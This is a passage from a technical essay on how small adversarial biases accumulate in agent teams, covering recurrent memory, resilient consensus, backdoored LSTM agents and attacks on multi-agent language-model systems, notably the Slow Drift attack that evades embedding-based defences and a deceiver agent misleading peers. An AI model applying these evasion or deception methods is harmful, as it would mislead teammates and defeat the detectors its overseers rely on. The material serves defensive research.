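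Robust aggregation would make an important difference because, to keep the residual shift constant, the attacker has to change the false reading as the car drifts. Once the car is two metres off course, the reading has to be about two metres wrong. If the attacker only added a fixed offset to the sensor, the estimator would correct part of the error at each step and its error would level off. In a team whose honest members all report the same position, a median would prevent the false reading from growing to two metres. The theorem carries over best where no honest teammate measures the quantity that drifts, or where messages report changes, as with the raft.

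### Bounded states and fresh observations

The errors in the table can't keep growing in a gated network, because its hidden state is bounded. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) proves that each number in a GRU's hidden state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate that are both in that range. The error in any one number can therefore never exceed 2, so the line for a = 1 must flatten out long before it reaches 100.

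This is correct, but the limit still allows the memory to be completely wrong. If −1 stands for "beacon to the west" and 1 for "beacon to the east", an error of 2 reverses the answer. Much smaller errors can matter too. If the range from −1 to 1 represents a search area one kilometre wide, an error of 0.02 shifts the position by 10 metres. The LSTM's separate memory vector has a weaker bound. Miller and Hardt show that no number in it exceeds 1 / (1 − f), where f is the keeping gate's largest value. If f is 0.99, the bound is 100.

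Fresh observations protect the receiver better. If it sees the beacon itself and moves its estimate 20 per cent of the way towards what it sees, the old error shrinks by 20 per cent at that step. Regular corrections like this have the same effect as a lower retention factor, and even occasional ones help. Suppose the memory is perfect, each false message adds 0.1 to the error, and the receiver sees the beacon every tenth step and halves its error. The error eventually swings between 1.0 just after a look and 2.0 just before the next, instead of reaching 10 after 100 steps.

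But agents communicate mostly about things they can't see for themselves. Drift attacks are therefore most dangerous when messages are most useful, such as while drone 1 is in cloud and gets no corrections from its own observations.

### Do trained networks forget?

Training might produce contractive networks, in which old errors fade without correction. The evidence is mixed and comes mainly from systems other than teams of communicating agents.

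Miller and Hardt give the best evidence for contraction. They trained ordinary LSTMs on text, and none of the models met their conditions for stability. They then measured stability using only real text and hidden states that a search could reach. The hidden states moved closer together over about 80 steps for a model that predicts characters and about 100 for one that predicts words. This is reassuring for very long episodes, but much less so for an episode of 50 or 200 steps, because an error can grow for a long time before a contraction over 80 steps has much effect.

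Miller and Hardt also forced the networks to be stable at every step. This made no difference in modelling music and little in labelling travel queries, but on word prediction, perplexity (a measure of error) rose from 95.7 to 113.2. They point out that a stable network can't have long-term memory, since by definition it loses a fixed share of every difference at each step. An agent that has to remember a message for 200 steps can't also forget a false one in 20, unless it can tell them apart. Yoshihara and colleagues found the same tradeoff in an LSTM that predicts water levels in two connected tanks. A stronger penalty on long memory made the network recover faster from a disturbance but predict less accurately.

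Other findings suggest that networks readily acquire long memories. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, a 2020 analysis, finds that the GRU's update gate makes eigenvalues cluster near 1, and that the LSTM's forget gate has a similar effect. This may help to explain the long recall of the untrained memories that Wang and colleagues tested. Training can also create a long memory. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks to add up a random signal. Starting from small weights, the networks learned the task by developing a single eigenvalue separate from the rest. If a team's task rewards adding up messages, training will probably produce the kind of memory that a drift attack needs.

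Control theorists have worked out conditions that guarantee a gated network is input-to-state stable, meaning that its starting state eventually stops mattering and the size of its inputs then limits the size of its hidden state. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gives one such condition, which engineers can check after training or impose during training. This property is not enough to limit drift, because it limits how large the hidden state is but not how far it is from the state it should be in.

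The more useful property is incremental input-to-state stability. It requires that for any two runs,

distance between hidden states ≤ (a term that fades over time) + (a term that depends on the largest difference between inputs).

If an honest run and an attacked run start from the same state, the second term is an upper bound on the accumulated error. For a one-number memory, this bound is b / (1 − a). The property therefore guarantees that drift levels off, though possibly at a high value. Not every GRU has this property. In the small GRU that Wang and colleagues constructed, two runs that start at different values may never converge.

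Bonassi and colleagues derive conditions on a GRU's weights that guarantee incremental stability, and acknowledge that these conditions may be very conservative. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes this conservatism to worst-case bounds that have to hold everywhere. A GRU that meets the conditions is safe from unlimited accumulation of small biases, but one that doesn't could be safe or vulnerable.

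### Cells that stayed shifted

In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct evidence from reinforcement learning. They trained an LSTM agent that saw only the squares around it to cross a grid with holes. They also gave it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. If a coloured patch appeared for a single step, the agent was meant to head for a different destination for the rest of the episode.

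Yang and colleagues then ran this agent and a normal one 350 times each, with and without the patch, and recorded the numbers in their memories. Some numbers didn't change, and others jumped briefly, then returned to normal. In the backdoored agent, a few stayed shifted long after the patch had gone. When they changed these numbers by hand, the agent still avoided the holes but switched destination.

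This proves that an LSTM agent can hold the effect of one input for a long time and base its goal on it, but not that ordinary agents do. Training rewarded this agent for remembering the patch, and the normal agent showed no such lasting shift. Yang and colleagues still expect that normal agents would sometimes need a memory like this, for instance to complete a long U-turn after getting stuck.

One of their accidental findings is closer to a drift attack. On a 23-by-23 grid with no holes, the backdoored agent always went to the wrong destination even though the patch never appeared. Between about steps 23 and 30, a run of ordinary observations, rather than any single one, moved the long-lasting numbers in its hidden state out of their normal range. The grid was unlike those the agent had trained on, and nobody chose the observations to cause harm, but the case shows that harmless-looking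 inputs can together flip a stored goal.

Small biases add up differently when the memory works like a switch. Suppose an error below 0.5 shrinks by a factor of a = 0.9 at each step, while an error above 0.5 locks in. With a bias of 0.04 per step, the error levels off at 0.4 and does no lasting damage, however long the attack continues. With a bias of 0.1, the error crosses the threshold after seven steps, and the attacker can then stop because the error is locked in.

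### The drone's position is also a memory

Even a network that forgets quickly can't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose drone 1's hidden state contains an estimate of the crosswind's speed, and the drone flies sideways at that speed to cancel out the wind. The retention factor is 0.9, and at each step false messages add 0.1 metres per step to the estimate.

When the attack stops after 100 steps, the error in the wind estimate is 1.0 metre per step, close to its limit, and the drone is 91 metres off course. Fifty steps later, only half a per cent of the error in the hidden state's wind estimate is left, but the drone has drifted almost another nine metres and ends up 100 metres off course.

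In general, the final displacement is the length of the attack times b / (1 − a). Faster forgetting reduces it, to 20 metres at a = 0.5, but the displacement still grows with every step of the attack because the position has a retention factor of 1, regardless of the network. Ud din and colleagues draw the same distinction for vehicles, where the estimator on its own is stable but the vehicle's true state diverges.

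The drone may be able to return if it has satellite positioning and knows where it should have been, although it will have lost time and battery charge, but a car can't undo a collision. The displacement also changes what the agent sees next. A drone 100 metres off course sees different ground, and its honest reports of that ground affect its teammates too.

Researchers can measure the error in the agent's memory separately from the error in its physical path. For the memory error, they can record the agent's observations during an attack, then feed them to a copy of the network together with the messages the compromised sender would have sent honestly. The memory error is the difference between the agent's hidden state and the copy's. The physical error is the difference between the agent's path during the attack and its path in an unattacked episode. This error would remain even after the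 hidden state was reset.

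## How drift spreads through shared beliefs

So far in the drone example, the honest drones 2, 3 and 4 have made the same reports whatever drone 1 believed. In most teams, though, every agent both sends and receives. Once drone 1's hidden state is wrong, its reports are wrong too, and its teammates include them in their next median. This moves the honest spread, and the attacker can then push the median away from a centre that has already shifted.

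A shared belief is an estimate of the world that several agents hold and keep updating from one another's messages. Drift can build up in a shared belief even if each agent alone would forget a false message within a few steps.

### The honest centre moves

Suppose all four honest drones are in cloud. In every round, each one takes the median of all five reports, including its own, and moves a fraction z of the way towards it. Let c be the average error of the four honest estimates, and let β be the distance by which drone 5 can push the median away from that centre. Then

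median error(t) = c(t) + β,
c(t+1) = (1 − z) × c(t) + z × median error(t) = c(t) + zβ.

With fixed senders, the same update levelled off at β. Here the old error doesn't fade, because the part each drone loses comes back in its teammates' reports. The shared error therefore has a retention factor of 1, even though each drone alone has a retention factor of 1 − z.

This recursion assumes that β is constant, but β depends on the honest spread, which shrinks as the drones all move towards one median. The table follows two teams with z = 0.5, whose honest estimates start with errors of −2, −1, 1 and 2 metres. Drone 5 always reports the same value as the third-lowest honest drone, which makes that value the median. The first team only averages. The second is tracking a raft, and after averaging, each drone adds its own measurement of how far the raft has moved. Those measurements have errors of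 −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 metre, which cancel out across the team.

| Round | Errors, averaging only | Centre | Errors, with new measurements of movement | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5, 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.25 | 0.75 | −1, 0, 2, 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.75, 1, 1.13 | 0.88 | −0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 |
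| 20 | all about 1 | 1.0 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 10 |

The team that only averages ends up one metre off and stays there, while the raft team moves half a metre further off every round. From round 9 on, every honest agent's estimate in the raft team is above the team's highest honest starting estimate.

No single round looks unusual. The honest estimates still span four metres, and drone 5 still reports exactly what an honest drone reports, although by round 20 that value is 11 metres from the truth. Even if drone 5 now became honest and reported the team's centre, the team would remain 10 metres off. In the vehicle example, a median over honest teammates would have stopped the false reading from growing along with the error, but this protection depends on the teammates not drifting themselves.

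### Resilient consensus keeps drift within a range

The team that only averages is one case of a general theorem, which is the best counterexample to the idea that small biases must add up. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies networks in which every node starts with a private number and all the honest nodes must agree on one value. Plain averaging fails because a single node that never changes its value eventually pulls all the honest nodes to that value. If three honest nodes start at 0 and a fourth node always reports 100, the honest values rise to 25, 44 and 58 in the first three rounds and approach 100.

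The W-MSR rule assumes that at most F of a node's neighbours are compromised. Each honest node drops the F largest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It drops the smallest values below its own in the same way. It then replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

A short proof shows that this keeps honest nodes safe. Suppose a value higher than every honest value survived the trimming. The node must already have dropped F values at least as high, so F + 1 of its neighbours would have values above every honest value. This can't happen because at most F are compromised, and the same reasoning rules out values that are too low. Every value in the average therefore lies within the current range of honest values, and so does the average itself. The same argument applies in every round, so no honest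 value ever leaves the honest nodes' starting range.

The guarantee holds on any network and for an attack of any length, even if the attacker knows the whole network, coordinates several compromised nodes and sends different messages to different neighbours. The rule is also memoryless, meaning that a node keeps only its current value and no record of past messages. False messages can change that value, but they can never move it outside the range of values that honest nodes held at the start.

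Whether the honest nodes also agree depends on which nodes receive values from which others. LeBlanc and colleagues consider networks with at most F compromised nodes, each of which sends the same value to all its neighbours. They prove that agreement requires every pair of non-overlapping groups of nodes to meet at least one of two conditions. Either every node in one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 nodes across the two groups each have that many neighbours outside their own group. In their example, eight nodes form two groups of four, and each node receives values from its whole group and from two nodes in the other. With F = 2, every node can discard both outside values as extreme, so two groups that start with different values never agree, even with no attacker.

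The attacker can still influence where in the range the team ends up, as the one-metre error in the table shows. LeBlanc and colleagues consider the guarantee reasonable if any value in the starting range is acceptable, for instance when many sensors each take one reading and the readings are close together.

The guarantee is looser for estimates with several coordinates. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) describes the guaranteed region when agents trim each coordinate separately as a box that spans the lowest to the highest honest starting value in each coordinate. If the honest estimates all lie along a road from the south-west corner of a map to the north-east corner, the box also contains the north-west corner, where no honest agent thought the target was.

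### New measurements and lone witnesses

**The range guarantee requires every new honest value to be a weighted average of current honest values.** The two teams in the table differ in whether they meet this requirement. The raft drones add a measurement of movement in each round, so an honest estimate can land outside the current range, and the next round's range then includes it. Even if the measurements aren't biased as a group, their errors keep the honest estimates apart. This leaves a gap between the centre and the median's highest possible value, which the attacker can use again in every round.

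Measurements of the raft's position, as opposed to its movement, pull the team back. Suppose that after each round every drone also moves a tenth of the way towards its own noisy sighting of the raft, and that the noise keeps β the same. Then

c(t+1) = 0.9 × (c(t) + zβ),

and with zβ at half a metre the centre levels off at 4.5 metres. If the drones move only a hundredth of the way, it levels off at 49.5. Sightings do put a limit on the drift, but the limit can be far outside the range in which the team started.

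A single drone with a clear view can't do this for the others. In round 20 the honest errors are 8, 9, 11 and 12. If drone 1 comes out of the cloud and reports the correct position, the sorted errors are 0, 9, 11, 11 and 12. The median is still 11, as it was when drone 1's error was 8, because the median limits the influence of any single report, whether false or correct.

The same problem arises in control theory. *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (2018) proves that honest agents using W-MSR can follow a reference to an arbitrary value only if at least F + 1 agents behave as leaders. With one compromised drone, at least two drones must have the right answer. The median in the drone example needs more than two. If drones 1 and 2 both report the truth, drones 3, 4 and 5 still form a majority, and the median stays at 11.

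*Dynamic Leader-Follower Consensus with Adversaries* (2025) warns that methods designed for other resilient-consensus problems can leave large tracking errors when the reference changes over time. It proposes new versions of W-MSR in which agents relay values over several links. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (2023) considers agents that each receive a changing signal and try to track the average of all the signals. Because compromised agents can lie about their signals, the honest agents cannot track the true average, so they track the average over a set of trusted agents. This gives the team a well-defined target, but only if its designers can protect some of the agents in advance.

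The range guarantee will rarely apply directly to agents that learn their own messages. A recurrent network takes in a new observation at every step, and its next hidden state isn't a weighted average of its teammates' hidden states. The network may also amplify the errors it passes on. If an error of 1 in the aggregated message led to an error of 1.1 in each agent's next message, the common error would roughly double every seven rounds while it was small, even after the attacker had stopped. The theorem comes closest to covering teams that exchange explicit position estimates and do nothing but average them between sightings.

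### The Slow Drift experiment

*When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing an attack that follows the spread among honest agents as it changes. In its experiment, groups of language-model agents answer a question, read their neighbours' latest answers and reasons, and answer again. After the last round, the group combines the answers, for example by majority vote. Compromised agents try to lead the group to a particular wrong answer.

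The defences in this study judge each message by its embedding, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The attack called Slow Drift chooses, in each round, the message that turns the most honest agents towards the wrong answer, subject to two limits:

- distance from the honest messages' region in the current round ≤ τ,
- distance from the attacker's own previous message ≤ ε.

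The limit τ works like a per-round bound, except that the attacker sets it in order to stay hidden. The honest region depends on the discussion so far, so if honest agents adopt part of the attacker's argument, the region moves and the attacker can move with it. The limit ε prevents sudden jumps, but over ten rounds it still allows a total movement of 9ε.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that such an attack can escape detection if its messages stay close enough to honest ones. Suppose a detector gives every honest message a score of at least γ and accepts any message that scores 0 or more. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the detector must accept every message within γ/L of the honest region. With γ = 2 and L = 4, this margin is 0.5. Training a detector on crude attacks can widen the margin by making γ large, because crude attacks are easy to separate from honest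 messages.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini, all small or dated by the standards of 2026. The tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (harder reasoning problems). The agents communicated in a star, a chain or a sparse random network. Two existing defences, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, look for unusual embeddings in the network of messages. Zhang and colleagues propose a third, which blocks or discounts messages when the sender's model gave low probabilities to its own words.

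The comparison between individual attacks covers only Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. It includes an "obvious" attacker of the kind used in earlier studies and two further attacks that try to evade embedding-based defences. Benign Wrapper keeps each message close to the honest ones but doesn't require the messages to shift gradually. Chaos Seeding makes honest agents disagree, which widens the spread of their messages. The table gives the group's accuracy in per cent.

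| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Slow Drift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

Without a defence, Slow Drift lowers the group's accuracy by 28 points and the obvious attack lowers it by 44, so staying hidden makes the attack less damaging. G-Safeguard restores 21 points against the obvious attack but only 7 against Slow Drift. Under Slow Drift, the group does slightly worse with GUARDIAN than with no defence. These results support the claim that Slow Drift is harder to filter out, but they don't show that it does more harm once a defence is in place, since accuracy with G-Safeguard is almost the same under both attacks. Benign Wrapper does more damage than Slow Drift against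 all three defences.

The confidence defence nearly restores normal accuracy under Slow Drift. But it needs the probabilities from inside the sender's model, and an attacker who fully controls a teammate could presumably falsify those too.

For the other models and tasks, Zhang and colleagues report only averages over the three evasive attacks. Undefended GPT-4o-mini fell from 76.4 to 64.5 per cent on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.2 to 58.6 per cent on GSM8K.

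Zhang and colleagues found that compromised agents became harder to tell from honest ones over successive rounds. They scored how well each kind of signal separated the two groups, averaged over the evasive attacks. The score for embeddings fell from 0.60 in the first round to 0.50 in the third, which is probably no better than guessing, and the score for confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.55. They attribute this to honest agents repeating what the attacker has told them, which makes the two groups' messages more alike. Blocking low-confidence messages from the start slowed the decline, and the confidence score was still 0.75 in the third round. The attacker's answer also won more often in denser networks: 16 per cent of cases in the sparsest random network, compared with 48 per cent when every agent could hear every other.

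The experiment is weaker as evidence that small biases accumulate. On the multiple-choice task, the attacker backs the wrong answer from the first round, so only its reasoning and apparent confidence shift gradually. An attacker that kept backing the wrong answer without changing its tone might have done as much harm, but the experiment doesn't test one that is equally hard to detect.

### Drift with and without an attacker

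An honest team can drift too. In the raft example, the measurement errors cancel exactly in every round. If they were independent, the team's centre would wander by roughly two metres in 20 rounds, compared with 10 metres under attack. A team that is two metres off therefore has no reason to suspect a teammate. Attributing drift to an attacker requires knowing how far the same team drifts without an attacker.

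In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared groups of honest agents with groups that included a deceiver. Five agents each saw only some of an object's moves and had to work out where it ended up. They ran the same 120 stories both ways with three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. The deceiver had seen the final location. With that agent's vote left out of both counts, the groups reached a majority for the true location in 72.5 per cent of the honest runs and 14.2 per cent of the runs with a deceiver.

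Most of the 99 unsuccessful honest runs ended without agreement, while about half of the 309 unsuccessful runs with a deceiver ended with a majority for the false location. The deceiver withheld a key piece of true evidence and added a false one, so the lie may not account for the whole difference. Most of the gap appeared as soon as the agents read each other's testimony, so this was mainly one large error rather than a slow accumulation.

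False beliefs can also enter a group without anyone intending to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a three-agent group a misleading passage and then let the group debate. To separate the effect of the passage from the effect of debate, they compared each debate with a vote among three agents who had read the same material but never spoke to each other. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote without discussion, and on questions of moral judgment it was 7 to 12 points worse when the debate ended in a vote. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was often better, by up to 24 points when it ended in a vote. Communication can therefore help correct an error as well as amplify it.

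The misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often than uninformed agents did, and it caused 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for an uninformed peer. It wasn't unusually persuasive, since uninformed agents who disagreed with it switched to its answer no more often than they switched to an uninformed dissenter's. The difference between the misinformed agent and an uninformed one is a little like that between a constant bias and random noise of the same size, although Becker and colleagues don't describe it that way.

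Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models the spread of false claims with an equation much like the one for a hidden state:

H(t+1) = P × H(t) + new errors.

H lists the share of false claims in each agent's output, and the matrix P describes how much each agent adopts from the others. As with a hidden state, the eigenvalues of P determine whether old errors fade or grow. In five-round tests with six agents and no attacker, the share of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times the share in the first. With an attacker, the ratio was between 1.12 and 1.45, and it was highest when the attacker had corrupted the system's fact-checker.

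The measurements fit the model only loosely. For agents in a ring, Jamshidi estimates that each false claim leads to 0.86 further ones. False claims should therefore die out, but their share grew by a factor of 1.18. New errors in each round could explain this, or the model's linear equation could be a poor description of language models.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest parallel to an error that agents share and that doesn't fade. One compromised agent promoted an invented claim to five honest ones for several rounds. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and could search a simulated web. Any honest agent that accepted the claim published an article on that web supporting it. When asked directly and alone, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1 per cent of the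 claims. After ten rounds in a group, acceptance ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and the network.

In a further test with two of the smaller models, the compromised agent became inactive after round 5. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping the compromised agent active would have added at most 2.6 points. The claim therefore persisted without its source, but the agents' private memories may not have sustained it alone, because the old articles stayed on the web and honest believers kept publishing new ones.

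### How far text resembles a hidden state

The agents in this last study rewrite their memory every round. Each agent summarises its old memory, the messages it has received, its search results and its own conclusion into a new text. This update has the same form as a recurrent network's. In both cases, a false message can affect decisions long after the receiver no longer has the message.

Both kinds of memory also tend to lose the source of their content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that present systems keep no reliable record of which source changed a belief. An early error can then enter memory as an assumption and later look like independent support. The raft team has the same problem. By round 20, three honest teammates roughly confirm drone 1's estimate, but all four drones got their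 error from drone 5.

The comparison fails because drift in a hidden state adds up small errors, such as a number that is off by a tenth, whereas an agent that reads a false claim usually accepts it, rejects it or remains unsure. Beliefs also have no exact equivalent of a retention factor, since a sentence copied from one summary to the next can last indefinitely without fading. The sentence remains readable, so someone can find it and contradict it, but Yu and colleagues still found 27.8 per cent acceptance after a correction was sent to every honest agent.

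A language model's own knowledge also works somewhat like a fresh observation. The four Qwen models that Yu and colleagues tested accepted 97.8 per cent of the most plausible claims but 82.4 per cent of the impossible ones. A drone in cloud, however, has no general knowledge it could use to locate the beacon.

The largest difference is that a language-model agent reads its neighbours' messages in full, and unless a separate filter removes a message, nothing limits how far that message can move the agent in a single round. The experiments therefore test how a false belief spreads and survives among honest agents, but not whether a long series of small biases can get past a median.

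## How attacks are coupled across time

A median limits the size of each bias, but the attacker can still plan the biases in different rounds together. An attack planned this way is time-coupled. A drift attack, for example, pushes in one direction for a long time. Another time-coupled attack strikes only at the few moments in an episode when a wrong action would do a lot of harm. Which of the two does more harm depends on the limits the attacker faces and on what the receiver remembers.

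### Four limits on an attacker

Let b_t be the shift that the attacker causes in the aggregated message at step t. Researchers limit it in four ways:

- A cap per step: no single b_t may be larger than a fixed size.
- A cap on change: b_t may differ from the previous shift by only so much.
- A cap on the total: the sizes of all the shifts may add up to only so much.
- A cap on the number of attacked steps: only so many of the shifts may differ from zero.

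Robust aggregation imposes the per-step cap. The other caps usually reflect the attacker's resources or its wish to stay hidden, as in the Slow Drift attack on language-model agents.

The table compares the caps for a receiver with perfect memory (a = 1). A cap of 0.1 per step applies in every row. The cap on change is 0.02, the cap on the total is 0.3, and the attacker may attack at most three steps.

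| Limit | Strongest attack | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per step alone | 0.1 at every step | 1.0 | 10 |
| Plus a cap on change | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, then 0.1 at every step | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Plus a cap on the total | 0.3 in all, divided in any way | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plus a cap on attacked steps | 0.1 at any three steps | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The cap on change hardly hinders a drift attack, which loses 0.2 at the start and nothing afterwards. The cap rules out an attack that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, but the errors from that attack would mostly cancel anyway.

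The cap on the total stops the error from growing with the length of the episode. The attacker can still drift, for instance by 0.003 at each of 100 steps, but this only makes the attack harder to detect. The cap on attacked steps rules out drifting at every step, so the attacker has to choose which steps to attack.

If the receiver forgets, the attacker must also choose when to use its limited budget. With a = 0.9, three biases of 0.1 leave an error of 0.27 after ten steps if the attacker sends them last, but 0.13 if it sends them first.

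The error an attacker can cause also depends on how the total budget is measured. The certificate by Kumar and colleagues limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, rather than the plain sum. With a budget of 0.3 measured this way, the attacker can send 0.1 at each of nine steps, for an error of 0.9, or 0.03 at each of 100 steps, for an error of 3.0. This kind of budget favours small changes spread over many steps, and the error it permits under perfect memory grows with the square root of the episode's length.

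### The attacker's planning problem

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that finding the best attack on an agent with a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can make permitted changes to the state of the world or to the victim's observation, action or reward. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker observes the current situation and chooses a change, then the victim and the world respond with fixed probabilities.

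An attacker who knows the victim's policy and the environment can compute an optimal attack with standard planning methods. An attacker who knows neither can learn an attack through repeated interaction. In both cases, the attacker only needs a fixed rule that chooses a change based on the current situation.

The victim in this proof has no memory and acts only on its current observation. For a recurrent receiver, the attacker's description of the situation must also include the hidden state, since the same false message can have different effects on different memories. With this extension, the value of a situation to the attacker is

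V(s, h) = max over permitted b of [harm now + γ × expected V(s′, h′)].

Here s is the state of the world, h is the receiver's hidden state, and s′ and h′ are their values at the next step. The bias b affects later harm by changing the receiver's memory, h′, and by changing the receiver's action, which affects the world, s′. If several honest agents have memories, h contains all their hidden states.

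Limits that span several steps also add to what the attacker must track. Under a cap on change, it must track its previous bias, and under a cap on the total or on the number of steps, it must track how much it has left.

The formula defines the best attack but doesn't make it easy to find. McMahan and colleagues show that the attacker's problem is only moderately larger than the victim's original one when the sets of possible states, observations, actions and rewards are finite. A hidden state of 128 continuous numbers doesn't meet that condition. A black-box attacker also can't see the hidden state, and would have to infer it or do without it.

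The defender's problem is harder still. McMahan and colleagues prove that when an attacker can alter observations, finding the best policy against an optimal attacker, even approximately, is NP-hard in general. This case includes communicating agents, because messages are part of what a receiver observes.

### Why greedy choices can fall short

A greedy attacker chooses whatever does the most harm at the current step. Suppose the attacker can send drone 1 either of two false messages at each step. A false gust warning puts the drone 10 centimetres off course for that step only. A false report of the raft's movement puts it 2 centimetres off course for the rest of the episode.

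The greedy attacker always sends the gust warning. Over 20 steps, the distances off course add up to 2 metres with this attack and 4.2 metres with false movement reports. Over 100 steps, the totals are 10 metres and 101 metres. The two attacks do equal harm in a nine-step episode, and the greedy attack does more harm in shorter ones.

The greedy attacker can avoid this mistake if it judges each message by its effect on all future rewards. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) describes a greedy attack of this kind, which tries to lower the agent's expected return without access to the environment. On Atari games it did more damage than earlier attacks. Choosing one step at a time is therefore not a weakness in itself, and the formula above also picks one bias at a time.

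The attacker can still misjudge a bias if it evaluates each one as though it were the last. In the switch-like memory described earlier, small errors fade but an error above 0.5 locks in. A single bias of 0.1 looks nearly worthless, but seven in a row push the error above 0.5. The attacker has to take the other six into account to see the value of the first.

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared attackers with and without this foresight. Both knew the agent's network and altered its actions. The short-sighted attacker had a cap on each step and chose each change as though no others would follow. The other planned a sequence of changes within a time window, under a cap on their total, and revised the plan at every step according to its remaining budget. With the same overall budget, the planned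 attack did significantly more damage.

However, the planner took its later changes into account and could also save its budget for vulnerable moments. The result supports planning in general, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from accumulation or from timing.

### Pong and the long-term goal

An early study of such attacks, *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018), used a sequence of small perturbations to give an agent a different goal. The victims were eight agents trained to win at Pong, a video game similar to table tennis. To make them hit the ball into the middle fifth of the opponent's line instead, the attacker trained a network that added a perturbation of limited size to every screen input.

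Over 40,000 frames, the agents hit the middle about 100 times without an attack. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained for that goal from the beginning. The largest perturbations in the main test were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judge that they wouldn't disturb a human player.

These agents had no recurrent memory. Each acted on its four most recent processed screen images, so errors from false pixels could not accumulate in a hidden state. One perturbed action affected the next through the positions of the ball and the paddle. A series of small perturbations can therefore serve a long-term goal without corrupting any memory, so an attack's success over a whole episode does not prove that memory was involved.

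### GRAD and smooth perturbations

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that real disturbances are usually coupled across time. For example, wind that blows from the south-east now will probably still do so a second later. Most earlier research let disturbances change freely from one step to the next. They limit both the size of the disturbance at each step, as is usual, and how much it can change between steps, generally setting the second limit to a fifth of the first. An attacker pushing as hard as it can in one direction then needs ten steps to push equally hard in the opposite direction.

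The GRAD defence treats training as a game between an agent and an attacker. It keeps a pool of each. In every round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing attackers and a new attacker against a mixture of the existing agents, then adds both to the pools. Training ends at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much from another policy. The convergence proof assumes a fixed number of discrete actions and nearly optimal training in each round. The experiments use robots with continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

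Liang and colleagues tested five simulated robots, including a hopping leg and a humanoid. They trained a new attacker against each finished agent and averaged the agent's reward over 100 episodes. Under coupled attacks on the robots' observations, the reward with GRAD was on average 45 per cent higher than with the strongest alternative. Under attacks on the humanoid's actions, GRAD's advantage was 40 per cent when the attacks were coupled and 17 per cent when they were not.

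In another test, the cap on change applied to the average of the attacker's last ten perturbations. GRAD scored 2,736 on the humanoid, while two other defences scored 2,017 and 1,573. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, GRAD scored 4,439 and the better of the other two scored 4,228, a difference within the stated variation.

This is good evidence for training against coupled attackers, but much weaker evidence that errors accumulate in memory. The agents had an LSTM with 64 numbers in its hidden state, so small errors could have built up there, but Liang and colleagues measured only rewards. They suggest that steady pushes to one side make it harder for a robot to keep its balance than alternating pushes do, and one of the other defended agents did tend to fall to one side under coupled attacks. But pushes can also add up in a robot's body, since each one tilts it a little further, and this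 would happen even if its network had no memory.

Liang and colleagues also varied the cap on change. Against one existing defence, the attack was strongest with the cap at 0.02 and became weaker as they loosened it. Any attack that satisfies a tight cap also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the cap can't make the best possible attack weaker, only harder to find. Liang and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the cap helps the attacker's training by narrowing the search. The result therefore doesn't show that smoother attacks are inherently more harmful.

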